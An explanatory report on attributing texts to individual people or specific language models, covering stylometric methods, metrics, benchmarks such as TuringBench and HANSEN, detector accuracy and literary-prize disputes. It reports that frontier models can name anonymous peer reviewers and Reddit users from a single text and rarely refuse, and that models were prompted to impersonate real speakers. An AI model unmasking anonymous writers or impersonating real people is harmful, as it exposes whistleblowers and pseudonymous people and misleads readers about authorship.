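# Attributing Text to Individual Human Authors and Specific Language Models

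## What does it mean to attribute a text to a particular person or model?

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding which writer produced a text, using the text as the main evidence. Literary scholars use it on anonymous or disputed works, and investigators use it on threats and suspicious suicide notes. Many methods use stylometry, which measures features of writing style such as how often a writer uses certain words, how long the sentences are, and where the commas go. For most of the field's history, every candidate was a person. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good deal of ordinary prose, so the candidates can include models too.

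Attribution is easy to confuse with two related tasks. Verification means deciding whether the same writer produced two texts, without having to name that writer. AI-text detection means deciding only whether a person or a model wrote a text.

Suppose a magazine receives an unsigned film review written by Claude Opus 5.5. The editor suspects two contributors, Ana and Ben, and two models they both use, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A correct detector returns "a model". A correct attribution method returns "Claude Opus 5.5". A correct verification method, given the review and a column known to be Ben's, returns "different writers". If Ana had written the review, the detector would have returned "a person", and the editor would still not know whether Ana or Ben wrote it.

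Attribution has drawn more research than verification. In *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 studies from 2015 to 2024, of which 59 covered attribution alone, 22 verification alone and 12 both. They left out work on telling models apart, except where researchers had added machine text to a dataset as a single extra class. Across the whole literature, few studies attribute text to both people and models.

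### The task stated formally

Let x be a text, H a set of people and M a set of models. The union H ∪ M is the candidate list. An attribution method is then a function f with

f(x) ∈ H ∪ M ∪ {none of these}.

In the magazine's case, H contains Ana and Ben, M contains the two models, and f has five possible values. Researchers rarely study f in full. They merge members of the list into one class or drop H or M, and these simplifications produce the familiar tasks.

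| Task | People | Models | Possible answers for the film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attribution | separate | separate | Ana, Ben, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| AI-text detection | merged | merged | person, model |
| Attribution among people | separate | dropped | Ana, Ben |
| Attribution among models | dropped | separate | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Attribution among models plus a human class | merged | separate | person, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra |

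The last row is very common. La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, define their task as assigning each text a label from a set that has one "human" label and one label for each model. *Every Step Counts* (2025) uses "model attribution" for identifying the specific model, or even the specific version of it, when there are no human candidates.

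A method can name the exact model that wrote a text (Claude Opus 5.5), or it can group models by family (Claude Opus) or by lab (Anthropic). *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for computer code, includes a family-level task on the grounds that naming every individual model becomes impractical as the number of models grows.

Merging answers such as "Ana" and "Ben" into "a person" loses information and hides mistakes. That Ana wrote a review implies that a person wrote it, but not the reverse. A method that attributes Ana's review to Ben names the wrong author but still correctly detects that a person wrote it. Merging a method's answers therefore never lowers its accuracy, so a high detection score is weak evidence that the method could identify individual authors. If models are instead dropped from the list of candidates, a method that cannot decline to answer will name a person even when a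 model wrote the text.

### Candidate lists and reference samples

How much weight an attribution deserves depends on what the researcher knew beforehand. In a closed-set problem, the true writer is always on the candidate list. An open-set method must be able to return "none of these" because the true writer may be missing from the list. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024), a survey of the field, calls these problems closed-class and open-class. The film review is a closed-set problem only if the editor is right about the four suspects. If a third contributor wrote it, a closed-set method will still pick one of the four.

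In open-world attribution, the method must name a text's author without a list of candidates. Until recently, this was hardly practical. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, correctly named the writers of 55.5% of a set of peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. It also identified the username behind 31% of Reddit comments without additional context.

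When there is a list of candidates, the method usually learns each candidate's style from reference samples, texts that the candidate is known to have written. For a short list, researchers often train a classifier with one output per candidate. For a long one, they tend to rank candidates by similarity, for instance with a style embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts by the same writer get similar numbers. A researcher with access to a model can generate as many samples as the budget allows, but a person's samples are limited to what that person has already written. Huang and colleagues recommend using human samples from before LLMs came into wide use, because a later text under a person's name may be partly a model's work.

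### How to read the scores

Suppose a test contains 100 texts, 80 by one model and 10 each by Ana and Ben, and a method sorts them as follows.

| True writer | Named as Ana | Named as Ben | Named as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (10 texts) | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben (10 texts) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The model (80 texts) | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of texts for which the method's first choice is the true writer. Here it is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. (When a method ranks a long list, researchers also report recall-at-k, the share of texts for which the true writer is among the first k names.) Accuracy is high even though the method missed eight of Ben's ten texts, because the model wrote most of the test texts.

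Macro-F1 corrects for this. It starts from each writer's precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts attributed to the writer that they actually wrote, and recall is the share of the writer's texts that the method attributed to them. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

- Ana: precision 8/10, recall 8/10, F1 = 0.800.
- Ben: precision 2/2, recall 2/10, F1 = 0.333.
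- The model: precision 80/88, recall 80/80, F1 = 0.952.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, (0.800 + 0.333 + 0.952) / 3 = 0.695. Ben's score therefore counts as much as the model's, even though he has an eighth as many texts.

Among texts that should not receive a given label, the false positive rate is the share that do. In AI-text detection, the label is "model", so the rate is the share of human texts labeled as machine-written. Merging Ana and Ben into one class raises the method's accuracy to 0.92, because its two confusions between them no longer count as errors. Yet it labeled 8 of the 20 human texts as machine-written, a false positive rate of 40%. In attribution, each candidate has a separate rate. Ana's is about 2%, because the method attributed 2 of the 90 texts by others to her. Even so, 2 of the 10 texts attributed to her are not hers, which matters a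 great deal if the attribution leads to an accusation.

Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, even when one class is a single model and another is a group of people. La Cava and colleagues tested methods on news articles in 18 languages, with seven models and one human class, so all the journalists together made up one eighth of the score. The best methods scored 0.93, compared with 0.125 for random guessing. This is strong evidence that these methods can identify those seven models, but a method could reach that score without being able to tell one journalist from another.

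### From the Federalist Papers to TuringBench

The standard example of attribution among people is a study of The Federalist, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 in support of the US Constitution. Historians disagreed over whether Hamilton or Madison had written 12 of them. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) treated the two men as a closed set of candidates and used 48 papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison as reference samples. The two wrote alike, with average sentence lengths of 34.55 and 34.59 words in the undisputed essays. Words such as "war" were also unreliable evidence, because their frequency depends on the topic. The analysis therefore relied mainly on function words, the grammatical words that writers use whatever the subject. The most useful was "upon", which Hamilton used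 about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

For each chosen word, Mosteller and Wallace calculated how probable the observed count would be if Hamilton had written the paper and how probable if Madison had. They then added up the logarithms of the ratios:

log odds = Σ log [ P(count of word i | Hamilton) / P(count of word i | Madison) ].

In a 2,000-word essay, Hamilton would be expected to use "upon" six times and Madison 0.33 times. Under the Poisson distribution, the simplest model of rare events, the chance that the word never appears is about 0.0025 for Hamilton and 0.72 for Madison, so its absence favours Madison by nearly 290 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace found such odds too high because a writer's rate for a word varies from one piece to the next, and they preferred a distribution that allows for this variation. For one paper, the choice of distribution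 changed the odds by a factor of 22,000. After further corrections, the odds still favoured Madison for all 12 papers. The weakest were 80 to 1 for No. 55, followed by 800 to 1 for No. 56.

*The Exact Analysis of Text* (Nerbonne, 2007) credits Mosteller and Wallace's study with two principles that most work on authorship has since accepted: looking at frequent words and combining many individually weak clues. The study had favourable conditions, with only two candidates and dozens of samples for each, and Mosteller and Wallace themselves saw "plenty of room for original ideas" on choosing among many authors. Rudman (2012) disputes their result, arguing that many or all of the 12 papers were collaborations. Mosteller and Wallace had considered whether Madison heavily revised drafts by Hamilton, but thought it unlikely because the revisions would have had to be enormous. Rudman holds a minority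 position, but if he is right, f cannot give the correct answer for those papers, because it returns only one writer per text.

Language models became common candidates in attribution studies around 2020. In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, Uchendu, Le and colleagues gave news headlines to eight text generators and collected 1,066 articles from each, along with 1,066 by journalists. They posed three problems: whether two texts came from the same source, whether a human or a machine wrote a text, and which of the nine sources produced it. On the third problem, the best attribution method reached an average F1 of 0.90. Human-written articles were the hardest to recognise, with an average F1 of 0.54 across the 13 attribution methods tested.

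A year later, *TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) enlarged the design to 19 generators and one human class. Several of the generators were different sizes of one system, such as GPT-2, so part of the task was to identify the exact model. The dataset held 168,612 articles after cleaning. All articles from one headline went into the same set, training or test, so that methods could not score well by recognising a story. The best method, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model, reached an accuracy of 0.82, where chance was 0.05. *Whodunit?* (2022) notes that this 20-way task already contains AI-text detection, because the 19 generators can be counted as a single machine writer.

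TuringBench also offers a plausible reason why the human class was so hard to identify. In its plot of the articles' linguistic features, each generator's texts clustered in a small area, while the human texts spread across the whole plot. Merging the journalists into one class shortened the list of candidates but left that class with no single style to learn. All of these generators predate ChatGPT, so the scores don't show how well anyone can identify a current model.

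### Four problems under one name

By 2024, "authorship attribution" covered so many versions of the task that Huang and colleagues sorted them into four problems, which they present as increasingly complex.

Human-written text attribution identifies which person wrote a text, as in the Federalist problem, where all the candidates are people. LLM-generated text detection distinguishes human writing from model output, treating all people as one class and all models as another. LLM-generated text attribution identifies the specific model or human responsible for a text. Although this definition allows for individual people, Huang and colleagues report that researchers commonly group all human writers together, on the grounds that people vary more in style and proficiency than machines do. They cite an exception with seven human classes and three models.

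Human-LLM co-authored text attribution concerns texts that a person drafted and a model revised or extended, or the reverse. A full answer would name every contributor, so the attribution function f would have to return a set of writers. In practice, researchers mostly use three categories (human, machine and mixed), which don't identify individual writers.

So researchers usually study these four tasks without a single list of candidates that keeps every person and every model separate. Huang and colleagues leave attribution with such a list to future research, along with identifying the particular people and models behind a co-authored text.

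## Why name the writer instead of sorting texts into human, machine and mixed?

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for identifying the writer more specifically. A single human class ignores the differences between people, which researchers on human authorship have spent decades learning to use. And when a person and a model write something together, the label "mixed" doesn't show what each contributed.

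How much this matters depends on what somebody will do with the answer. For some decisions, "human or machine" is enough.

### Why researchers merged the people

Researchers usually put all human writers in one class because human style varies much more widely than the style of any one model. This variation could also be a reason to split the class, but splitting it requires several texts by each of many known people, and most datasets with machine text don't have them.

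Huang and colleagues list 21 such datasets. All support AI-text detection, six support naming the model, and three support work on co-authored text. Many can't be used to tell people apart because they don't identify individual writers. Some older collections do, such as the Blog Authorship Corpus, which holds over 680,000 posts by more than 19,000 bloggers, but it dates from 2006 and so contains no LLM text. Machine text is cheap to add, whereas collecting many texts by each of many people is slow and expensive. The three-way scheme therefore reflects which data were easy to get and doesn't show that people are too alike to tell apart.

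### What a perfect sorter leaves unresolved

Suppose a collection contains texts by 50 people and 10 models, and each of the 60 is equally likely to have written any given text. This uncertainty can be measured in bits, where one bit is the amount removed by the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying the writer takes log₂(60), or about 5.9 bits. Now suppose a sorter correctly labels every text as human, machine or mixed.

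| Correct label | Possibilities left | Bits unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 people | log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 |
| Machine | 10 models | log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 |
| Mixed (one person and one model) | 50 × 10 = 500 pairs | log₂(500) ≈ 9.0 |

For a text by one of the people, the correct label removes only log₂(60/50), or about 0.26 bits, of uncertainty. A random guess among the 50 people would then be right one time in 50. The machine label removes more, about 2.6 bits, because it rules out 50 of the 60 candidates. The mixed label leaves the most unresolved, and even the right pair of names wouldn't show who wrote which passage.

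These figures assume that all the candidates are equally likely, which is often false. If an investigator has already narrowed the candidates to one person and one model, the label "human" or "machine" is enough to identify the writer. The value of a coarse label therefore depends heavily on what else the investigator knows.

### How accurate detection is now

Coarse detection has improved quickly. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, by Atrey Desai and colleagues, tested 72 language models on the same 860 documents. It divided the documents into four cases, according to whether a person or a model had the ideas and which of them wrote the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 now does so 94.4% of the time. The paper also tested Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector.

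| Ideas by | Prose by | Claude Fable 5.2 | Pangram 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Model | Person | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Model | Model | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Person | Model | 81.2% | not scored |
| Average | | 94.4% | 97.5% |

Pangram's average is higher only because it leaves out the hardest case. Over the three cases that both faced, Fable 5.2 averages 98.8%.

Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of the fourth case because of a disagreement over definitions. Their benchmarks count a text as machine prose if a model has edited it at all, and in one dataset the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. A better detector wouldn't resolve this, because the dispute is about which label is correct. Stating what the person and the model each did would avoid the problem.

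False accusations are now rare, at least on the texts tested. Among 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none as machine-written and Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, flagged one. Given the sample size, Pangram's result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.03%. The rate may be higher on recent writing. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had labelled human, though a model may have written some of them.

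### Where a name would help

Huang and colleagues argue that when a model produces illegal or harmful text, investigators need to pinpoint the model responsible to address legal obligations. A victim or regulator who knows only that a machine wrote the text doesn't know which company to approach. Naming the model can also make a finding easier to check. Huang and colleagues describe a detector that stores a model's outputs and searches them for passages similar to a disputed text. If a model runs only on its maker's servers, the maker is best placed to keep this store, so an investigator has to know which maker to ask. The store would contain users' private conversations, which is a serious drawback, and the method can't help with models that people download and run themselves.

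AI-text detection can't catch undeclared ghostwriting by another person. If a student pays a graduate to write an essay, a perfect detector will correctly label it human. To catch this, the teacher has to compare the essay with the student's earlier work. The teacher needs attribution to find out whether the same graduate has also written for other students in the class.

Literary prizes produced the best-known disputes of 2026. In May, Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad and Tobago, became one of five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove". Readers began to allege that he had used AI. According to AP's *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago* (2026), scrutiny intensified when Granta, which published the winning stories, disclosed that it had put the question to Claude. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), quoted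 Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". According to Claude, any human core lay in a few unusual passages that AI had elaborated around. This theory involved two contributors, but the label "mixed" would not have shown how much of the story was Nazir's, which was the point in dispute.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated without AI tools. It interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, according to *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* by its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026). The foundation was satisfied that AI had not written the stories, which would mean that Claude was wrong. Nazir later won the overall prize from 7,806 entries, while Granta ended its long partnership with the competition, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth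 Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes a similar dispute that followed in the autumn. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the story that won Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing, and later that Pangram rated all 25 previous winners fully human. Kundizeza denied using AI. Investigators reviewed his drafts and timestamps, established that he had spent 27 hours on the story, and let the award stand.

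In both cases the organisers relied on records of how the author had worked, so neither shows that attribution would have settled the matter. But the organisers already had a name and wanted to know whether that person had written the story, and comparing it with the author's earlier work addresses that question more directly than a detector does. The comparison would most help a writer whose ordinary style resembles a model's, because their stories from before LLMs would show the same habits. Relying on detectors also raises a question of fairness. NPR notes that all the authors accused in the year's prize disputes were nonwhite, and that a 2023 study found many detectors consistently misclassified non-native English writing as AI-generated. Most studies of Pangram, a later detector, have found no such errors.

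In peer review, the editor normally knows who was supposed to write the report. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram labelled 770 of 1,559 recent reviews from open-review journals as AI-generated. That count doesn't measure how many of the reviewers had read the paper, because some may have asked a model to polish a careful assessment while others had it do the whole review. Naming the model could also matter if a journal allowed reviewers to use only one approved system.

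Forensic linguists, who analyse language as evidence in legal cases, face the widest range of questions. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists typical ones: whether a text is AI-generated, whether a particular person wrote it, which model probably produced it, what role AI played, and whether somebody ghostwrote or patched it. Mikros concludes that a choice between "AI" and "human" is rarely adequate for this work. In the Unabomber case, twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked an anonymous manifesto to the writings of Ted Kaczynski. A detector that correctly labelled the manifesto "human" would not have helped investigators identify him.

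Mikros recommends treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis when a case depends on who wrote something. Suppose a threatening letter resembles a suspect's writing. Besides asking whether the suspect or somebody else wrote it, an examiner now has to ask whether the suspect had a model write it, or an enemy used a model to imitate the suspect. A detector would return "machine" in both cases involving a model, although the suspect is responsible in the first and framed in the second. Naming the model might not separate them either, since both people could have used the same one. The examiner would also need evidence about who gave the instructions.

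### Is "AI or not" enough?

Many decisions depend only on whether a writer used AI. If a school bans it from an essay, a correct "machine" label establishes the breach, and it hardly matters whether the student used Claude or Gemini. Coarse detection is also cheap. Desai and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, at $27 per thousand documents. Each name added to the candidate list is another chance to be wrong, and a false answer does more damage when it names a person. Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when many texts are screened. If the Commonwealth Foundation had screened 7,806 human-written entries, it could have expected about one false accusation from a detector that wrongly flags 0.01% of human texts, and 39 from one that wrongly flags 0.5%.

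This argument works for outright bans on AI. It works less well where the rules allow some help from a model, because the decision then depends on how much help the writer had, and it doesn't apply to ghostwriting by people. Methods that name the writer can also give a coarser answer when the evidence supports nothing more, so a method that can't distinguish between two models can still identify a text as machine-written.

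### Would model families do?

*AICD Bench* offers the compromise of naming the model's family. Labs release models so often that a classifier trained on every current version will soon be given text from one that wasn't in its training data. But that data probably includes older models from the same family, so the classifier may still get the family right. That would be enough for many purposes, since a complaint about a text usually goes to the company, whichever version wrote it.

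The benchmark's results are discouraging. Its families are close to what this report calls labs, although Google's Gemini and Gemma models count as two. Each method had to attribute a piece of computer code to one of 11 families or to a human. The best method had a macro-F1 of 0.33, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. Averaged over the methods tested, macro-F1 was 0.149 for models that had appeared in training and 0.046 for new models from the same families, which is where families were supposed to help. Several very weak methods pull these averages down, though, and some of the errors are less serious than they look. For example, the best method mistook more than half of the Gemini programs for Gemma's, but Google makes both models.

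The evidence from prose is more favourable. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the source of machine-written stories, news articles and op-eds, it got the lab right for 59.9% of texts, the family for 41.0% and the exact model for 10.7%. Naming the lab or family is enough when the aim is to find the company responsible, but the exact model matters if a fault affects only one version.

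The compromise doesn't help with human authors, who have no equivalent of a model family. A researcher could sort them by age or native language, a task known as profiling, but knowing the age group of someone who wrote a threatening letter isn't enough to hold that person responsible.

### The danger to anonymous writers

Naming a person can expose a private identity, which naming a model doesn't do. Peer reviewers, whistleblowers and people who post under pseudonyms depend on anonymity, and most of them have done nothing to justify losing it. They also can't easily protect themselves because, as Desai and colleagues point out, deleting their online writing doesn't remove it from models that have already learned from it. The strongest models can already name many reviewers and Reddit users from a single text, and they rarely refuse to try. From this point of view, merging all people into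 one class is a useful safeguard, and researchers should identify models as precisely as they can without identifying individual people.

One reply is that ordinary commercial products already have this ability, so people who rely on anonymity are better off knowing how exposed they are. That is a good reason to measure the risk with suitable precautions, but a much weaker reason to build better tools for unmasking people. As precautions for their largest set of confidential reviews, Desai and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, and the one author who already had access ran every experiment without sharing the reviews with the others.

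A more convincing reply is that many legitimate uses don't involve searching the general public. A prize committee can, with the author's consent, compare a story to the author's earlier work. A court can compare a letter to the writings of a few suspects. A mistake could still do great harm in either case, but neither requires a method that can identify strangers. The privacy objection seems right when the candidates are everyone who has ever posted online, unless something like a court order has already established the need for a name.

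## What happens when people and models share one list, and when the list grows?

A long candidate list puts more people at risk of exposure and gives a method more ways to be wrong. If the list also includes models, the method might confuse them with the people. The main experiment on this, from 2023, used transcripts of speech.

### Human speakers and their imitators

*HANSEN* (Tripto, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) assembles 17 datasets of human speech, from podcasts to arguments before the US Supreme Court. It also includes texts that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2 and the open model Vicuna-13B generated for five of the datasets: TED talks, Spotify podcasts, speeches by US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) officials, interviews with chief executives, and tennis players' post-match interviews.

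Each prompt named a real speaker and asked for that person's talk or interview. For tennis interviews, the prompt also gave the opponent, the tournament, the result and the exact questions reporters had asked. For TED talks, it gave the speaker's biography, a description of the talk and its opening sentences. The models therefore covered much the same subjects as the people, which made it harder for a classifier to tell them apart by topic alone. All three models are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but few later experiments have used a comparable design.

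### How the two main classifiers work

Tripto and colleagues compared several attribution methods. The best on most datasets was also one of the simplest. It relies on character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, counting spaces and punctuation. The phrase "you know" contains six runs of three characters: "you", "ou ", "u k", " kn", "kno" and "now". The classifier counts every run in a text and multiplies each count by a weight that is larger for rarer runs:

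weight = log (number of training texts / number of training texts containing the run).

With 400 training texts, a run that occurs in 200 of them gets a weight of log 2, or about 0.7, while a run that occurs in only four gets log 100, or about 4.6. The text is now a long list of numbers, x, with one entry per run.

A standard statistical method called logistic regression then gives each candidate c a score, s_c = w_c · x + b_c. Here w_c holds one weight per run for that candidate, and b_c is a constant. The scores become probabilities through the formula

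P(c | x) = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k),

where the sum runs over all candidates. Training adjusts the weights until the true speakers of the reference samples get high probabilities. If one player says "you know" much more than the others, that player's weights for the six runs will tend to be positive. The sum resembles the log odds that Mosteller and Wallace calculated for the Federalist Papers, except that the computer sets the weights for thousands of character runs, whereas they chose a small number of words. Character runs capture word endings, contractions and punctuation as well as whole words. In HANSEN they generally beat word counts by 5 to 10%, and Tripto and colleagues suggest that fillers such as "err" and "uhh" may be part of the reason.

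The closest rival was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google had trained it to fill in missing words, so it already contained a good deal of information about English before anyone used it for attribution. BERT splits a text into words and word fragments, represents each as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts each item's numbers according to the text before and after it, so "court" ends up with different numbers in a tennis interview and in a legal argument.

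To use BERT for attribution, a researcher adds a final layer with one output per candidate, then trains both BERT and the new layer on the reference samples. This is called fine-tuning. A fine-tuned BERT can use word order and context, which short runs of characters mostly miss. But it has over 100 million weights to adjust, so it tends to need more text from each candidate.

### Replacing three speakers with three models

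In their first test, Tripto and colleagues compared a list of ten human speakers with a list of seven speakers plus the three models. Each model counted as one writer, whichever speaker it was imitating. The table shows macro-F1.

| Dataset | N-grams, 10 people | N-grams, 7 people and 3 models | BERT, 10 people | BERT, 7 people and 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
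| Spotify podcasts | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| SEC speeches | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Chief executives | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Tennis interviews | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Averaged over the five datasets, scores fell slightly, by 0.05 for n-grams and 0.03 for BERT. The rise for n-grams on chief executives may be due to inconsistent reporting, because the paper's appendix gives 0.85 for the same ten people, which would make the rise only 0.01. That dataset also had only about 60 texts from each model.

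The tennis result is more informative because the n-gram classifier's macro-F1 fell by 0.16 when the three models were added to the seven players, while BERT's rose by 0.03. The texts must therefore have contained enough information to separate the ten writers, and the n-gram classifier failed to use it. Macro-F1 doesn't show which writers the errors involved. If the n-gram classifier still scored 0.99 on the players, it would have averaged about 0.46 on the models, but the errors could also have been spread across both groups.

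The design removes three people and adds three models at the same time, so a change in the score could come from either. A test on the seven people alone would have helped separate the two effects. Still, the results give no reason to think that a model is consistently harder to identify from a list than another person would be.

### Did the models pass for the speakers?

The second test was much harder. Tripto and colleagues took the five speakers with the most samples and treated every imitation as a separate writer, so ChatGPT imitating one speaker and ChatGPT imitating another were different classes. With three models each imitating five speakers, the list had 20 classes, made up of 15 imitations and the five people. For comparison, they also ran the test with 20 human speakers.

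Classifiers scored much lower when people and language models shared one list. On TED talks, the n-gram classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.92 with 20 people to 0.37 with the mixed list, and BERT's fell from 0.84 to 0.51. Tripto and colleagues concluded that the language models could impersonate human speakers.

The classifier may simply have mixed up ChatGPT's versions of different players. If it labels ChatGPT's version of player A as ChatGPT's version of player B, it has correctly recognised the text as ChatGPT's rather than a person's, but the answer still counts as an error. A confusion matrix, a table of which writers the method mistook for which, would show how many errors were of this kind. The paper doesn't include one for this test or give the number of samples in each of the 20 classes.

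Some arithmetic can show which explanation fits better. First, imagine that the classifier always recognises the model but guesses at random among its five imitations. With equal numbers of texts, each imitation would have an F1 of about 0.2. If h is the classifier's score on the five people, then

macro-F1 = (5 × h + 15 × 0.2) / 20.

The score with 20 human speakers is a reasonable stand-in for h. If the models impersonated the speakers perfectly, the classifier would recognise the speaker being imitated but would have to guess among four sources, the real speaker and three models. Every class, and therefore the average, would then have an F1 of about 0.25.

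| N-gram classifier | 20 people | Mixed list, observed | Expected if it confuses one model's imitations | Expected if impersonation is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| SEC speeches | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Tennis interviews | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The first explanation comes within 0.03 of the observed score in all three cases. This match doesn't prove the explanation, since other mixtures of errors could produce the same averages, and five speakers with many samples should be somewhat easier to recognise than 20. But the score would have collapsed even if no model's text had been mistaken for a person's.

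BERT did better than random guessing at telling the imitations apart. Under the same assumptions about people, its scores imply an average F1 for the imitations of about 0.40 on TED talks, 0.36 on SEC speeches and 0.61 on tennis. So one model's texts differed depending on whom it was imitating. The difference may have been more in content than in style, because each player was answering questions about different matches.

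Other evidence suggests that models impersonate people poorly. Tripto and colleagues ran DetectGPT, a detector that needs no examples of the texts it will judge, on the tennis interviews. Its F1 was between 0.92 and 0.97, depending on the model, so the players and their imitators were usually easy to tell apart. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six newer models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers and measured how close each result came to the reviewer's real style. For five of the models, at most 2.5% of the imitations were close enough to pass as the same author's work. The sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 32.5%, largely because it copied whole sentences.

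### One human class beside many models

No later study seems to have put many named people and many models on one list. Researchers have instead returned to the older design, which puts all people in one class. Three recent examples differ mainly in how well they control for topic.

Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, produced by far the largest dataset. They gave 5,015 prompts to 12 models and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model, about three million texts. They added 25,000 essays for the human class. A fine-tuned BERT reached an accuracy of 0.71 across the 13 classes, where random guessing among equal classes would give 0.08, and an F1 of 0.91 for the human class. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and here used word counts, was much less accurate overall, at 0.54, but had an F1 of 0.99 for the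 human class.

Subject matter probably explains much of that 0.99. All the human essays answered the same 15 prompts, while the models answered those and 5,000 others. The 15 shared prompts had 25,000 human essays and 9,000 machine ones, so a classifier that recognised one of those subjects could answer "human" and be right almost three times in four without considering style. Length may also have helped to identify some of the models, since GPT-4's answers were limited to 250 tokens (words or word fragments) and most of the others' to 512. Smith and colleagues describe telling the 13 writers apart as "relatively straightforward", even though the best method misnamed 29% of the texts.

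In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) largely removed topic as a clue to authorship. They took 2,000 abstracts of research papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had models from four labs polish them, so the human and polished versions covered the same research. Classifiers choosing among seven classes (the originals, three GPT models, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude) were 56% to 73% accurate. F1 for the human class was between 0.75 and 0.85, and the classifiers mistook 16% to 31% of the human abstracts for a model's work. The task is also harder because a polished abstract keeps much of its author's wording, which makes the two kinds of text more alike.

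Gupta and Ishihara used their reviews for a similar test, with six models and one class for all 100 reviewers. No reviewer appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier had to recognise human writing from people it had not been trained on. Overall accuracy was about 0.87 with either word counts or a style embedding, and the classifier labelled more than 95% of the human reviews correctly. It did worst on Gemini 3 Pro, labelling less than 74% of that model's reviews correctly. Its most common error there was to label the reviews as human, as one might expect of texts with so many copied sentences.

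In all three studies, classifiers recognised human text better than text from the average model. In the 2020 study by Uchendu, Le and colleagues, by contrast, human articles were the hardest to recognise. Part of the reason for the change is that many current models produce similar text, so classifiers confuse them with one another, while fewer models produce text that closely resembles human writing.

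None of this shows that a method could name individual people on such a list. Gupta and Ishihara's data would allow a direct test, because they know who wrote each of the 600 human reviews. A list of 100 reviewers and six models would have 106 names, far more than HANSEN's 20. They also found that one style embedding, given a random pair of human reviews by the same author and a random pair by different authors, rated the same-author pair as more alike 96% of the time. They used this embedding to judge imitations and to sort the seven classes, but they didn't report a test with all 106 names.

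### Longer lists of people

Huang and colleagues say that current methods are weak on long lists, whether of people or of models. In HANSEN, Tripto and colleagues examined this problem on a small scale by repeating their tests on human speakers with longer lists, up to 50 speakers for TED talks, 30 for SEC speeches and 100 for tennis.

| Dataset and method | 10 people | 20 people | Longest list |
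|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks, n-grams | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| TED talks, BERT | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| SEC speeches, n-grams | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| SEC speeches, BERT | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Tennis interviews, n-grams | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Tennis interviews, BERT | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

Most scores fall as the list grows, and BERT generally loses more than n-grams do. The longer lists in these tests also had less text per person, with an average of 292 samples each when there were ten tennis players and 68 when there were 100. Tripto and colleagues think this explains BERT's larger drop, since large neural networks do worse with fewer words from each writer.

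TED talks are an exception, because the n-gram classifier performed almost as well with 50 speakers as with 10, even though the samples per speaker fell from 39 to 24. Tripto and colleagues cut long talks into segments, and they don't report keeping all the segments of a talk together in either the training or the test data. If segments of one talk ended up in both, the classifier could have recognised the talk by its subject, and adding speakers on other subjects would not have made that much harder.

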